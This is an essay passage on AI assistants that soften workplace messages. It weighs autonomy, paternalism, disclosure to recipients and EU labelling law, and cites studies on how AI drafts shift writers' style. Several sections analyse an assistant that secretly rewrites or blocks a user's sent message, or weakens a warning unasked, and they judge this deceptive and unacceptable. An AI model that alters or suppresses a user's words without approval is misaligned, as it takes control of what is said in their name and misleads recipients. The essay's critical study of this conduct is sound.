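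If the assistant rewrites the message after the engineer sends it and tells nobody, the engineer has no control over what it says. This is unacceptable even if the engineer would have approved the new wording, just as forging a signature is unacceptable even if the person would have signed. The engineer also bears the consequences of words they have never read. If payments fail on Friday, the colleague can produce a message in which the engineer was only "a bit worried", and the engineer will seem to have played down the risk.

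The last case is a rule that the engineer set for themselves. On a quiet Sunday, they tell the assistant to hold any message they write to a colleague after ten at night until they have reread it in the morning. At half past eleven on Tuesday night, they try to send an angry message, and the assistant holds it. Ulysses made a similar arrangement when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released.

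There is a good case for siding with the Sunday engineer, who was calm and made the rule for this kind of evening. But the Tuesday engineer may know something new, for example that the release has been moved up to six in the morning. The assistant can allow for both by letting the engineer override the rule with some effort, such as typing a reason. Someone who is merely furious may give up at that point, but someone with an emergency will type the reason.

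If the rule has the assistant hold late messages, the engineer still decides in the morning what to say. If it has the assistant soften them and send them at once, the engineer chose the policy but hasn't read the words sent in their name. If the employer imposed the same rule, the engineer would no longer be restraining themselves.

### How far suggestions steer the writer

The one-tap rewrite is the hardest of these cases to judge, and it resembles what many office tools already offer. How much autonomy it leaves people depends on whether they edit the suggestions or keep them as they are.

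*Exploring How AI-Suggested Politeness Strategies Influence Email Writing and Social Perception* (Zhang, 2025, University of Waterloo) describes a study in which 52 people wrote emails with AI suggestions that used different kinds of politeness. The writers tended to use the same kind of politeness as the suggestions. Non-native English speakers were affected more than native speakers, partly because the non-native speakers relied on the AI more.

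More deferential suggestions also tended to make writers see their relationship with the other person as more distant. An assistant that keeps offering "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly" might therefore make colleagues feel more like strangers. The experiment was small, and the only published version cited here is a master's thesis, so the effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

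*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that used whole drafts. It analysed emails by 175 full-time workers, about half of them Japanese and half American, each writing in their own language. Participants imagined writing to a boss they had known for years to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. They wrote one email alone. For each of the other two, they could request an AI draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic.

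On average, more than 85% of the words in the emails participants submitted came from the draft, and their style shifted toward the draft's too. Americans who had the apologetic draft used 4.9 more markers of indirectness or politeness per 100 words than when they wrote alone, and Japanese participants who had the direct draft used 3.7 fewer. Drafts that matched the writer's culture changed the count by about half a marker or less.

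It isn't surprising that people who keep nine words in ten send emails that sound like the draft, or that a draft unlike their usual style changes their writing more. Sakai and colleagues also chose the scenarios and drafts that differed most in style, and left out people who hadn't asked for both drafts. This exclusion removed about a third of the Americans, some of whom said they wanted to write what they really felt. The experiment is still useful for the one-tap case. Participants had to confirm that they really wanted to send the email to their boss, but they kept most of the draft, so a confirmation box doesn't show that the writer has made the words their own.

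Researchers use "psychological ownership" for the sense that a piece of work is "mine", whoever legally owns it. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), this sense can come from controlling the work, knowing it closely and putting effort into it, and people may claim authorship of an AI text without feeling that it is theirs.

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) measured the sense of ownership felt by 176 people who wrote an email alone and then a business proposal and a cover letter with AI help. (The order varied.) The AI suggested one sentence at a time, only on request, and each suggestion stayed grey until the writer accepted it. Even so, ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower with AI on a seven-point scale. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, since people might feel less attached to a proposal than to an email even if they wrote both alone.

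Half of the participants got suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership and also used about five percentage points more of the AI's text. A tool that imitates an engineer's style could therefore make them feel more like the author of a message while they write less of it. This makes a feeling of ownership weak evidence that the engineer controlled the message.

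Giving writers control seems to help more reliably. *Vibe Interventions* cites earlier work in which people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, while personalisation alone made no difference. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites findings that people felt more ownership when the AI edited their text than when it wrote it, and when they worked suggestions in by hand than when the software inserted them. This favours a tool that flags the word "careless" and lets the engineer retype the sentence, although retyping is slower than clicking a button.

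Writers can feel less ownership of a message that still says what they meant. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to answer posts that raised doubts about vaccines. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI from the start, and some wrote a draft and had an AI rewrite it. They then rated their own replies from 1 to 7. The table compares those who wrote alone with those who used the rewriting tool, the closest match to a softening assistant.

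| Writers' rating of their own reply | Wrote alone | AI rewrote their draft |
|---|---|---|
| It is effective | 5.69 | 6.16 |
| The tone is authentically mine | 6.28 | 5.74 |
| The thoughts are authentically mine | 6.35 | 6.18 |

The drop in authentic thoughts was too small to distinguish from chance. It was larger, and statistically significant, only for people who wrote with a general chatbot from the start. People were also more willing to post a reply in public if it expressed their real thoughts, whereas an authentic tone made no clear difference. Many senders may therefore be happy to hand over the tone as long as the content stays theirs. But the participants were arguing about vaccines with anonymous strangers who didn't know how they normally write. Colleagues do know this about each other, so the engineer's friends at work might notice at once that a message doesn't sound like the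 engineer.

HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'* describes a June 2026 survey of 921 US workers by Omni Calculator, a company that makes online calculators. A quarter of those who used AI for workplace messages said their writing no longer sounded like them, and nearly one in three caught themselves writing in an "AI style" without using AI. A company survey can't show that AI caused these changes, but the second figure would matter if it held up, because a habit picked up from hundreds of suggestions is harder to reject than a single suggestion.

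### Writers who gain control from the help

The engineer discussed so far can make a message sound the way they intend and sometimes chooses not to. Many people can't do this reliably, and an assistant may give them more control over how their messages sound.

*Collaborative Design for Job-Seekers with Autism* (2024) describes autistic people's anxiety that others will find them rude or misunderstand them. Many already ask people around them to check the "tone and manner" of what they write. If the engineer were autistic and had no software to ask, they might have to show a colleague a private complaint about another colleague to find out how it sounds. Asking software could be quicker and more discreet.

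*TwIPS* (2024) presents a prototype texting app that explains the tone and meaning of incoming messages, checks whether an outgoing message has the tone the writer intends, and suggests other wording where a reader might take it badly. Eight autistic people tried it in a laboratory, in AI-simulated conversations. They found it a convenient way to get clarification, and it helped them reflect on how they write.

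Eight people in a laboratory are too few to show how an app that checks tone against intent would work in an office. The design idea is more useful than the result. Such an app has no reason to make every message nicer. If an engineer means to sound angry, the app can confirm that they do, and they can leave the message alone. If they meant to sound concerned, they learn that the message sounds angry, which they wanted to know. A tool that treats all harshness as a mistake would soften the message in both cases.

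An assistant that rewrites only the autistic engineer's messages may also be unfair, because it leaves all the adapting to the engineer. *Collaborative Design for Job-Seekers with Autism* treats the breakdown in communication as two-way, since non-autistic people misread autistic people too. The colleague could also use a tool that explains that a blunt sentence probably isn't hostile.

People who write in a second language often lack the vocabulary to soften a message. Someone may know "careless" and "you must" but not the half-dozen milder phrases that a native speaker would choose between. An assistant that supplies those phrases gives the writer the same choice. The non-native speakers in the Waterloo study may have copied more because the suggestions were what they had been looking for, or because they trusted the suggestions more than their own judgement, and the emails could look the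 same in both cases.

In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) investigate what they call "pragmatic flattening", the systematic loss of a writer's own stance and of the politeness strategies their culture prefers, in AI-polished essays by Chinese university students. A Chinese engineer's careful way of raising a problem may not be an error. An assistant that offered several phrasings, with a note on how each is likely to come across, would give the engineer the vocabulary without deciding for them how polite to be.

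The same tool can reduce one engineer's autonomy and increase another's. This is a strong argument against removing these tools from the office, but a weaker one for turning them on for everyone, because people who want help can ask for it.

### Polished dissent

The engineer might also send the complaint to a manager. Organisational researchers call this employee voice, which is speaking up about a problem at work when it would be safer to keep quiet. In August 2026, The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* raised the question of whether a message still counts as speaking up if a chatbot has smoothed its wording.

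The article combines six pieces of research, not the single study its headline suggests. As the article describes them, none tested whether AI-polished dissent works less well than plain dissent. In one, ChatGPT made writing tasks faster and improved the results. Two were surveys on how awareness of AI relates to speaking up, not on AI-written messages, and their results conflicted. Among 203 service employees, those more aware of AI made fewer suggestions and gave fewer safety warnings. Among 319 hotel employees, awareness encouraged speaking up in those who had their manager's support and were eager to learn.

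In the closest study, by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, 1,100 participants doubted the sincerity of people who had relied on AI for much of a message. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* reports that the writers were supervisors and that criticism was strongest for messages of congratulation. Sincerity matters more in congratulations than in a warning that payments will fail, which is worth acting on if true, even if an AI wrote every word. The finding therefore doesn't easily apply to a junior engineer who raises a problem, though a manager who suspects a chatbot wrote the message might think the engineer doesn't feel strongly about it.

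Polishing a message may even help its author. In *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology summarises research in which managers were more likely to back an employee's idea when the employee expressed it in a respectful, friendly and humble way. If the engineer wants automatic checks on the merge process, a calm message may be more likely to get them.

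The more serious danger is that an assistant will soften a message its sender has already softened, as the junior pilots did by hinting. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) reports a field study at a global consulting firm, where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, the employee rated a theme favourably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. Even then, employees tended to soften the concern and avoid saying who was accountable. The study concludes that silence can "persist inside expression". If an assistant softened such a concern further, a manager could have nothing to act on.

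In the experiment with Japanese and American workers, one American who wrote alone to disagree with the boss said, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another, who had the apologetic draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked whether it would "be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change". A busy manager could easily answer the second message with a polite no.

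The News International is right, though, that difficulty with wording isn't the main reason people stay silent. In *Employees will share their voices when they know the company will listen*, Kang and Moon surveyed 550 US employees about silence caused by fear and by a sense that speaking up is futile. Helping with the first sentence can make a frightened employee a little braver, but an assistant can't make the manager fix the merge process.

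### When softening is paternalistic

Critics often call unrequested softening paternalistic. Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives three conditions for the charge. Someone must interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, they must do so without that person's consent, and they must do so only because they believe it will make the person better off or promote their interests or values. With this definition, the argument against unrequested softening runs as follows:

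1. Softening the engineer's message interferes with what the engineer says.
2. The engineer did not consent to it.
3. The point of it is the engineer's own good, for example to spare them regret or a bad reputation.
4. It is therefore paternalistic.
5. Paternalism towards a competent adult needs a strong justification.
6. Sparing someone the results of one harsh message is not a strong enough justification.

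So unrequested softening is wrong.

The first two premises clearly hold for a hidden rewrite. They barely hold for a flag, because it doesn't change the message and the engineer can dismiss it. The one-tap rewrite is in between, because the tap is a kind of consent but may not cover every change. Whether employees consent by accepting the company's software policy depends on how free they are to refuse it.

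The third premise is the most likely to be false. Employers may install these tools to protect recipients, or to protect themselves from complaints and lawsuits. The rewrite then isn't paternalistic towards the engineer, because it isn't done for the engineer's sake. But that does little to justify it, since a company that secretly changes the engineer's words for its own benefit can't even claim good intentions.

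The last premise distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only to make sure that people are acting knowingly and voluntarily. A hard paternalist will sometimes stop people even when they are. John Stuart Mill's example in *On Liberty* (1859) is a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought that a bystander may pull them back if there is no time to warn them, since they don't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, he thought the bystander should only warn them, because only the person crossing can judge whether it is worth the risk.

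A harsh message fits the second half of the example. The colleague's reaction to "careless" is uncertain, and the engineer may think the risk worth running if the message finally gets the tests done. Software can also always show a warning before the message is sent. So a soft paternalist can support a flag, and perhaps a short pause for someone typing in a rage at midnight. Once the engineer confirms that they meant it, the soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere.

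A hard paternalist would have to show that the assistant knows what is good for the engineer better than the engineer does. The bicycle-repair experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because the advice to sound assertive was bad. Hard paternalism might be easier to defend if a single message could ruin someone's life, but a message that calls a colleague careless very rarely will.

### Protecting the colleague

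An employer who says that the softening is for the colleague's sake needs a different kind of argument. Mill's harm principle allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others, not for the good of the people coerced. A company that stops the engineer from threatening the colleague can appeal to this principle without pretending to help the engineer.

But the principle sets only a minimum condition for interference. Someone who relies on it still has to show that there is real harm, that the interference would prevent it and that nothing milder would do. Mill didn't count every unpleasant experience as harm. The hospital experiment shows that rudeness can damage people's work, so not all harsh words are mere offence. But one "careless" in an otherwise accurate message is much less serious than a threat or a campaign of abuse. And a rewrite that weakens the warning about Friday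 may harm the colleague more than the insult would have, since the colleague will be the one whose code brought down the payment system.

Hidden softening can also be paternalistic towards the colleague who receives the message. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin described "impure" cases, where protecting one group means restricting another. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, who could have protected themselves by not smoking. Similarly, an assistant that secretly softens an engineer's message can restrict the engineer to protect a colleague who might prefer to read the original words. Many people would rather learn from a message that a teammate is angry with them than find out in a performance review. If nobody has asked the colleague, the employer can't assume that they want this protection.

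The colleague can settle this by choosing a filter. Someone who gets forty blunt messages a day might ask their own assistant to show a calm summary first and keep the originals one click away. The colleague has consented to this, so it isn't paternalism, and it barely affects the engineer's autonomy as an author. The engineer is entitled to decide what they say, but not to make the colleague read it in a particular mood, just as they couldn't object if the colleague asked a friend to read the message out in a gentler voice.

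An engineer who warns a colleague that "payments will go down" has an interest in the warning getting through. If the colleague's filter changes it to "some concerns about Friday", the engineer may wrongly believe they have raised the alarm. The colleague has then taken a risk on the whole team's behalf, so the freedom to filter is strongest for insults and weakest for warnings that other people depend on.

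### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Companies that build AI models have begun to publish documents on how they want those models to handle autonomy. Two of these documents matter here because office software often runs on the models they cover.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al.) in January 2026 and uses it to train its general-access Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about things "within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues note that people generally see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

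One of their examples applies to softening. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so an assistant that edits the content would be interpreting the request too liberally. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for a friendlier version of a warning hasn't asked the assistant to weaken it.

The constitution distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow and people, like the colleague, whose interests it should take into account. When Claude helps someone negotiate, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Similarly, when Claude helps the engineer with a message, it should care how the colleague is treated without acting as the colleague's advocate.

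OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec combines a few hard rules, which nobody using the model can override, with many defaults that people using it can change. Tone is one of the easiest defaults to change, and a user can change it implicitly. Truthfulness is harder to change and requires an explicit instruction. OpenAI says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society.

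OpenAI's example for harsh language is a user who asks the model to "roast" them (mock them for fun). The model should generally do it, because the request outranks the default against abuse. The example applies only partly to the engineer, because the user who asks for a roast is also its target, while the engineer's colleague hasn't agreed to anything. It shows that OpenAI doesn't forbid harsh words in themselves, but it doesn't establish how harsh a message one person may ask the model to write to another.

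Suppose the engineer now writes, "Make this shorter, keep it harsh, and keep 'careless'." Under either document, the assistant should probably do it. The engineer gets to decide how to criticise a colleague's work, the facts are true as far as the assistant can tell, and "careless" is a judgement about conduct that a manager might make in a review. The assistant could mention once that the word may start an argument about the insult and distract from Friday, but if the engineer still wants it, repeating the warning would be moralising.

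The answer changes if the engineer asks the assistant to claim five untested merges when there were three. That would deceive the colleague, and Anthropic wants honesty towards other parties, which counts against it. The answer also changes if the engineer wants a page of personal insults, because consideration for the colleague then weighs more and the engineer is no longer trying to get the tests run.

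Secretly softening a message fits poorly with both documents. Anthropic's essay example rules out unexpected changes of content when the user asks for an edit. OpenAI wants models that act on a user's behalf to avoid bad surprises and prefer reversible steps, and an altered message sent under the engineer's name is a bad surprise that can't be fully undone. However, an employer that builds Claude into its chat program can also give it instructions, and Anthropic wants Claude to follow these if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, as "Keep all messages professional" probably would.

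Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, but admit that training doesn't always succeed. An engineer who asks for a harsh but honest message should therefore read the result before sending it.

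## What the recipient should be told

An engineer who reads a softened message before sending it can see what the assistant changed. The colleague sees only the final version, usually with no sign that software helped to write it. A critic could argue that this is deceptive:

1. People treat the tone of a message as evidence of what the sender feels.
2. Softening changes that evidence.
3. Nobody tells the recipient about the change.
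4. The recipient is therefore likely to form a false belief, for example that the engineer is only mildly annoyed.
5. It is deceptive to give someone a false belief that a few words could have prevented.

So undisclosed softening deceives the recipient.

There is good evidence that people draw conclusions about a sender from tone. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 119 people to imagine a message from a friend after a community meeting had criticised plans for a neighbourhood fair. Some read an apology, and others read a message that blamed them. They then rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like that. The score was the "warm" rating divided by the sum of the two, so 0.5 means that both were rated equally likely. The apology scored 0.75 and the blaming message 0.39. Anger is a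 mood rather than a trait like warmth, but readers who judge a sender's warmth from a few sentences probably judge their anger too.

Heavy rewriting changes this evidence, since Llama's polishing removed more than half of the hostility signal. But the change isn't always misleading. If the engineer has calmed down before pressing Send, the softened version describes their mood better than the draft did. If they are still furious, "I'm a bit worried" misleads the colleague, just as it would if the engineer had typed it themselves.

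The colleague can therefore wrongly believe that the engineer is calm and that the engineer chose the calm words without help. A note about the assistant corrects the second belief but doesn't reveal how angry the engineer is.

A colleague has no claim to an unedited outburst, and people have always polished their letters. They ask friends to read drafts, copy apologies from templates and sign letters that a secretary wrote. A convention that everyone understands deceives nobody, which is why "Kind regards" doesn't mislead anyone about the writer's affection. People often defend AI help on the same grounds, but the defence holds only if recipients know roughly how common the help is and allow for it.

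An engineer who spends ten minutes looking for a kinder word than "careless" shows some concern for the colleague. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) explains this with signalling theory, in which a signal is more credible when it is harder to produce. A handwritten apology is therefore better evidence of remorse than a text message. If AI supplies the kinder wording with one tap, the colleague may credit the engineer with patience they didn't have. People could already get undeserved credit by copying an apology from a template, but AI makes this much easier.

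### Recipients rarely suspect an assistant

Zhu and Molnar tested whether readers consider that a message may involve AI help. They asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone named Alex. In one scenario, Alex was a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had written the whole email, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about who wrote it. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and skill.

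| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex (0 is the overall average) |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about AI judged Alex just as they would have judged someone who wrote unaided. Even a reminder that AI was possible had only a modest effect. If the "could be either" group averaged the two certain cases according to how likely each seemed, their ratings imply a probability of AI of

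(0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

or about one in five. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But a person who did so once or twice probably wrote most of their messages alone, so one in five may not be a bad guess for a single email. Readers may also have given Alex the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation seemed worse than a little naivety. The clearer sign of naivety is that people didn't consider AI at all until somebody mentioned it.

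In The Conversation, Molnar described two experiments with more than 1,300 people in which even frequent users of AI were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it. The reply about polished letters therefore fails for now, at least for messages that AI writes from scratch. Readers may well assume that a colleague's email has had some light editing, but the experiments didn't test whether they do.

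### What disclosure costs the sender

Senders have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using the ready-made replies offered by chat programs made people's language more positive, but that people made a worse impression if their partners thought they were using such replies. According to Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, suspected users seemed less cooperative and more dominant. So the same tool could help senders who used it unnoticed and hurt those suspected, perhaps wrongly, of using it.

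Telling recipients that AI wrote or helped write a message can in itself lower their trust in the sender. Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, showed people twelve emails, all written by humans, and told some readers that an AI system had written them or helped. Those readers trusted the senders less. One interviewee said they would have thought an email good if it had simply arrived in their inbox, but would be unhappy to learn that AI had written it.

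Sahebi and colleagues also summarise work by Schilke and Reimann (2025), who found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in analysts, professors and creative artists, among others. They argue that readers doubt whether the person acted legitimately, because readers can't tell which parts of the work the person did or who is responsible for it. In their view, a dislike of algorithms doesn't fully explain the loss of trust. However, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no evidence that labelling AI help harmed people's view of text messages, though most of its participants were university students in science and technology.

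The most detailed workplace figures come from the survey by Cardon and Coman (2025) on congratulatory emails. They asked 1,158 full-time US professionals to consider one of eight scenarios, which varied how much of the email AI had written and whether the participant or their supervisor had sent it. PsyPost and the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* give these results for supervisors:

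| Share of participants who agreed that | Little AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| the supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (with the AI prompt hidden) |
| the supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| the message was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

Participants also rated heavy users as less caring and less confident, but didn't find their emails less effective. Cardon said in USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* that supervisors who used AI for small edits faced almost no penalty.

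People judged their own use of AI much less harshly, rating it about the same whether the AI had done a little or a lot. Cardon's explanation is that people assume they would reread an email and make sure it sounded like them, but that a manager wouldn't. An engineer who has checked every word of a softened message could therefore think a label is harmless, while the colleague reads it as a sign that the engineer took a shortcut.

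The survey can't support the University of Florida summary's claim that employees can often detect AI-written text, because Cardon and Coman pointed out which passages AI had written. Cardon also notes that people in earlier research struggled to identify AI-written text. An earlier study by the same pair is slightly closer to the engineer's case, because it included a message correcting someone. *Should you use AI to write work emails?* (Alsup, 2024) reports that nearly 900 professionals took part. Once they knew that AI was the author, they found all the ChatGPT messages and one message from Google's tool less sincere and caring.

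A softening assistant edits what somebody has already written, and Sahebi and colleagues tested how disclosing similar help affects readers' trust. They showed 547 people an email or a social media post in favour of remote work, from someone called JT. They told some participants that JT had written it alone, some that AI had written it alone, and some that JT had used AI to "refine and present their thoughts". On a seven-point scale, the work email scored 5.53 for trustworthiness when people were told JT wrote it alone and 5.38 when they were told JT had help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It scored 4.11 when they were told AI wrote it alone. Disclosing AI help lowered the score more on social media, from 5.59 to 4.80.

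So admitting to AI editing in a work email may do the sender little harm. But participants had no history with JT, and JT wasn't angry with anybody.

#### When the message is a complaint

Most of this research uses friendly messages, but Khadpe and colleagues also tested unfriendly ones. In their second experiment, 280 people rated the sender's warmth from 1 to 7. A label stating that AI had helped write parts of the message lowered the rating from 5.59 to 4.76 for thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology. The rating rose from 4.08 to 4.22 for blame and from 4.08 to 4.31 for bragging, but neither change was statistically significant.

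Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence about the sender, rather than simply making the sender look bad. The first experiment fits this, because the label moved both the apology and the blame to 0.50, the score for a message that gives no clue. However, the change for blame was again too small to rule out chance, so it is safer to say that the label didn't hurt people who sent blame than that it protected them.

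The senders' perceived competence did fall, from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four kinds of message. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why the sender had used AI, about half of the reasons people gave were that the sender needed help finding the words, and very few were about bad character.

A softened complaint combines blame with kindness. If it carried this label, the colleague might give the engineer less credit for the kind wording but not resent the criticism more. The engineer can bear that loss, and it is fair if the assistant supplied the kindness.

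### Why each sender gains by keeping quiet

The penalty creates a dilemma. Suppose readers became suspicious enough to think that half of all emails like Alex's came from a chatbot. By Zhu and Molnar's formula, an unlabelled email would then earn an average impression of

(0.5 × 0.39) + (0.5 × −0.94) ≈ −0.28

Someone who had used the chatbot would still do better by hiding it, since they would get −0.28 rather than the −0.94 for admitting it. Hiding it would be better at any level of suspicion short of certainty. But someone who had written every word would also get −0.28, instead of the 0.39 they deserved. Adding "I wrote this myself" wouldn't help them, because chatbot users could add it too.

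Each sender gains by using AI to improve a message's tone, but all senders lose if recipients stop trusting tone as a result. Cardon expects scepticism about written messages to grow as AI text becomes harder to recognise. Khadpe and colleagues worry that people will have to express ever more warmth to have the same effect.

These are predictions, and experiments so far have found the opposite problem: readers trust tone too much. The dilemma is also weaker for small edits, where admitting to AI help does the sender little harm. Staying silent can also trouble the sender. NYIT's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026) summarises research in which people often felt guilty after passing off AI-written emotional messages as their own.

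Good intentions probably won't solve the problem. Participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7, and on average expected that disclosure wouldn't make them view a text more negatively. Yet those who learned that AI had written JT's whole message trusted JT much less. A vendor or employer could remove the advantage of not disclosing by labelling messages automatically, but if nearly every message carried a label, people would soon stop reading the labels.

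### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law already requires some marking, but the colleague may never see it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating or altering text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detecting the mark available. An amending regulation, which COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports came into force on 27 July, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

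There is an exception for "standard editing". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to grammar, spelling and minor polishing, but not to changes that affect a text's "meaning, style or intent". Softening changes style on purpose, so most softened messages would need a mark under this wording. But in the guidelines' example of a rewrite that needs a mark, the text's "style, structure and meaning" have all changed. If the assistant only deleted "It's careless and" from the engineer's message, the result might need a mark under the first wording but not the second. The full softened version probably needs one under both, because it also changes "will" to "could". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

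The rule also doesn't cover a suggestion of a single replacement word. The Commission exempts some output that stays within a company, but only if it is strictly technical, such as an engineering design, so an angry message about merges probably doesn't qualify.

Even when the rule applies, the mark is machine-readable, so the colleague would need a detection tool to find it. Article 50 requires visible labels for deepfakes and for some texts published to inform the public, but a message to one colleague is neither. It also requires disclosure when people interact directly with an AI system, but not when a person has properly reviewed and sent the text. An AI agent that handled the engineer's correspondence would have to disclose that it was an AI and whom it was acting for.

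Article 50 is harder to apply to a rewrite that the engineer never approved. No person reviewed the final text, but the assistant may not count as interacting with the colleague either, because the Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange and the two don't converse. The colleague most needs a notice in this case, but Article 50 may require only an invisible mark.

### Five designs compared

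Companies can tell recipients more than the law requires. The table compares five ways of handling the engineer's softened message.

| Design | What the colleague sees | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | The message alone | The engineer pays no penalty for getting help | The colleague may trust the tone too much |
| General label | "Written with the help of AI" | It is simple to apply to every message | It covers both a corrected comma and an invented apology |
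| Label naming the change | "Tone edited with AI, approved by the sender" | The colleague knows to be careful about the tone and can rely on the facts | It misleads if the edit also changed the facts |
| Original on request | A link to the engineer's draft | The colleague can check every change | It exposes the draft and can undo the softening |
| Notice only for unapproved edits | Nothing, unless the text changed without the engineer's approval | It is rare enough for people to notice | It doesn't cover edits that the engineer approved without reading |

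The general label is the weakest of the five, because readers tend to fill in the missing details unfavourably. Sahebi and colleagues describe a study in which people had less trust in news headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed no human had checked them. A label that names the change should leave less for readers to guess. Zhu and Molnar cite research on apologies in which AI help did less damage when it was limited to translation or grammar. If Schilke and Reimann are right that people distrust AI users because they can't tell who did what, a more precise label should also help. However, none of these experiments tested a "tone edited" label.

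A label saying that the assistant changed only the tone of a message must be accurate. If the assistant also weakened a refusal, the label is worse than none, because it gives the recipient a reason not to check what the sender meant.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest a different kind of notice that shows the sender's effort, such as their struggle to find the right words. This would restore some of the evidence of effort that is lost when people can make a message polite with one tap. But automatically showing how long the engineer spent on a message would feel like surveillance, and people could inflate the time by leaving a draft open.

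The engineer can do better than any of these labels by adding a sentence: "I was angry when I wrote this, so I had help with the wording." This keeps the colleague from wrongly assuming that the engineer was calm or chose the words alone. It suits messages where the feeling matters, such as an apology or a serious complaint, but would be out of place in a request to move a meeting.

It seems acceptable to leave ordinary edits unlabelled if the engineer has read and approved them, the message is true, and the engineer answers honestly if the colleague asks about them. When the engineer hasn't approved an edit, both the engineer and the colleague always need to be told. Telling them removes only the deception, because the engineer still hasn't agreed to the words.

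### Drafts and sent messages

A right to see the original would settle any doubt about tone, but it would take away much of the engineer's privacy. People use drafts to find out what they think. The engineer may type "careless" and then decide that it is unfair. If the colleague can open that draft later, the engineer has in effect said it after all, and the softening has only added politeness to the insult. Engineers who knew this would write their first drafts somewhere else, or stop asking for help when they were angriest.

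The colleague is entitled to know what the engineer decided to tell them, not what was in a discarded draft. If the colleague wonders whether "I'd rather not cover for it again" is a refusal, they can ask. A label can also show that the message was edited without revealing the earlier words. The Commission's guidelines favour this restraint, since they call for marks that record how a text was produced rather than who wrote it, and they don't require providers to keep a full history of changes.

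Once the engineer presses Send, the message is no longer a draft. The engineer has chosen the words and wants the colleague to read them, so if the assistant then rewrites the message, privacy is no reason for the employer to withhold the original. The colleague should be able to open it and see both the word "careless" and the news that payments will go down on Friday.

Approving changes without reading them falls between the two cases. An engineer who taps "Apply all" has accepted the new version, even if they missed a change, so the old version remains a private draft. If a misunderstanding comes to light later, the engineer can look up the draft and explain what they meant.

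## Blocking, delaying and hiding messages

A colleague puzzled by a softened message can ask what the engineer meant, but they can't ask about a message they don't know exists. An assistant can keep the colleague from seeing the engineer's message in four ways, which differ mainly in what each person knows afterwards.

| Method | What happens to the message | What the engineer knows | What the colleague knows |
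|---|---|---|---|
| Block with notice | It never arrives | That it didn't arrive | Nothing |
| Silent block | It never arrives | Nothing, so they assume it arrived | Nothing |
| Delay | It waits for a set time or for a reviewer | That it is waiting, if the assistant shows a notice | Nothing until it arrives |
| Recipient's filter | It arrives but stays hidden until the colleague opens it | Usually nothing about the filter | That there may be hidden messages |

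Employers can already set up most of these interventions in ordinary workplace email. Microsoft's *Mail flow rule actions in Exchange Online* lists what an administrator can do with messages that match a rule. The administrator can return a message to the sender with an explanation, or delete it "without notifying anyone". Other rules hold a message in quarantine or forward it for approval to a moderator or the sender's manager. Another rule can redirect the message to the manager without notifying either colleague.

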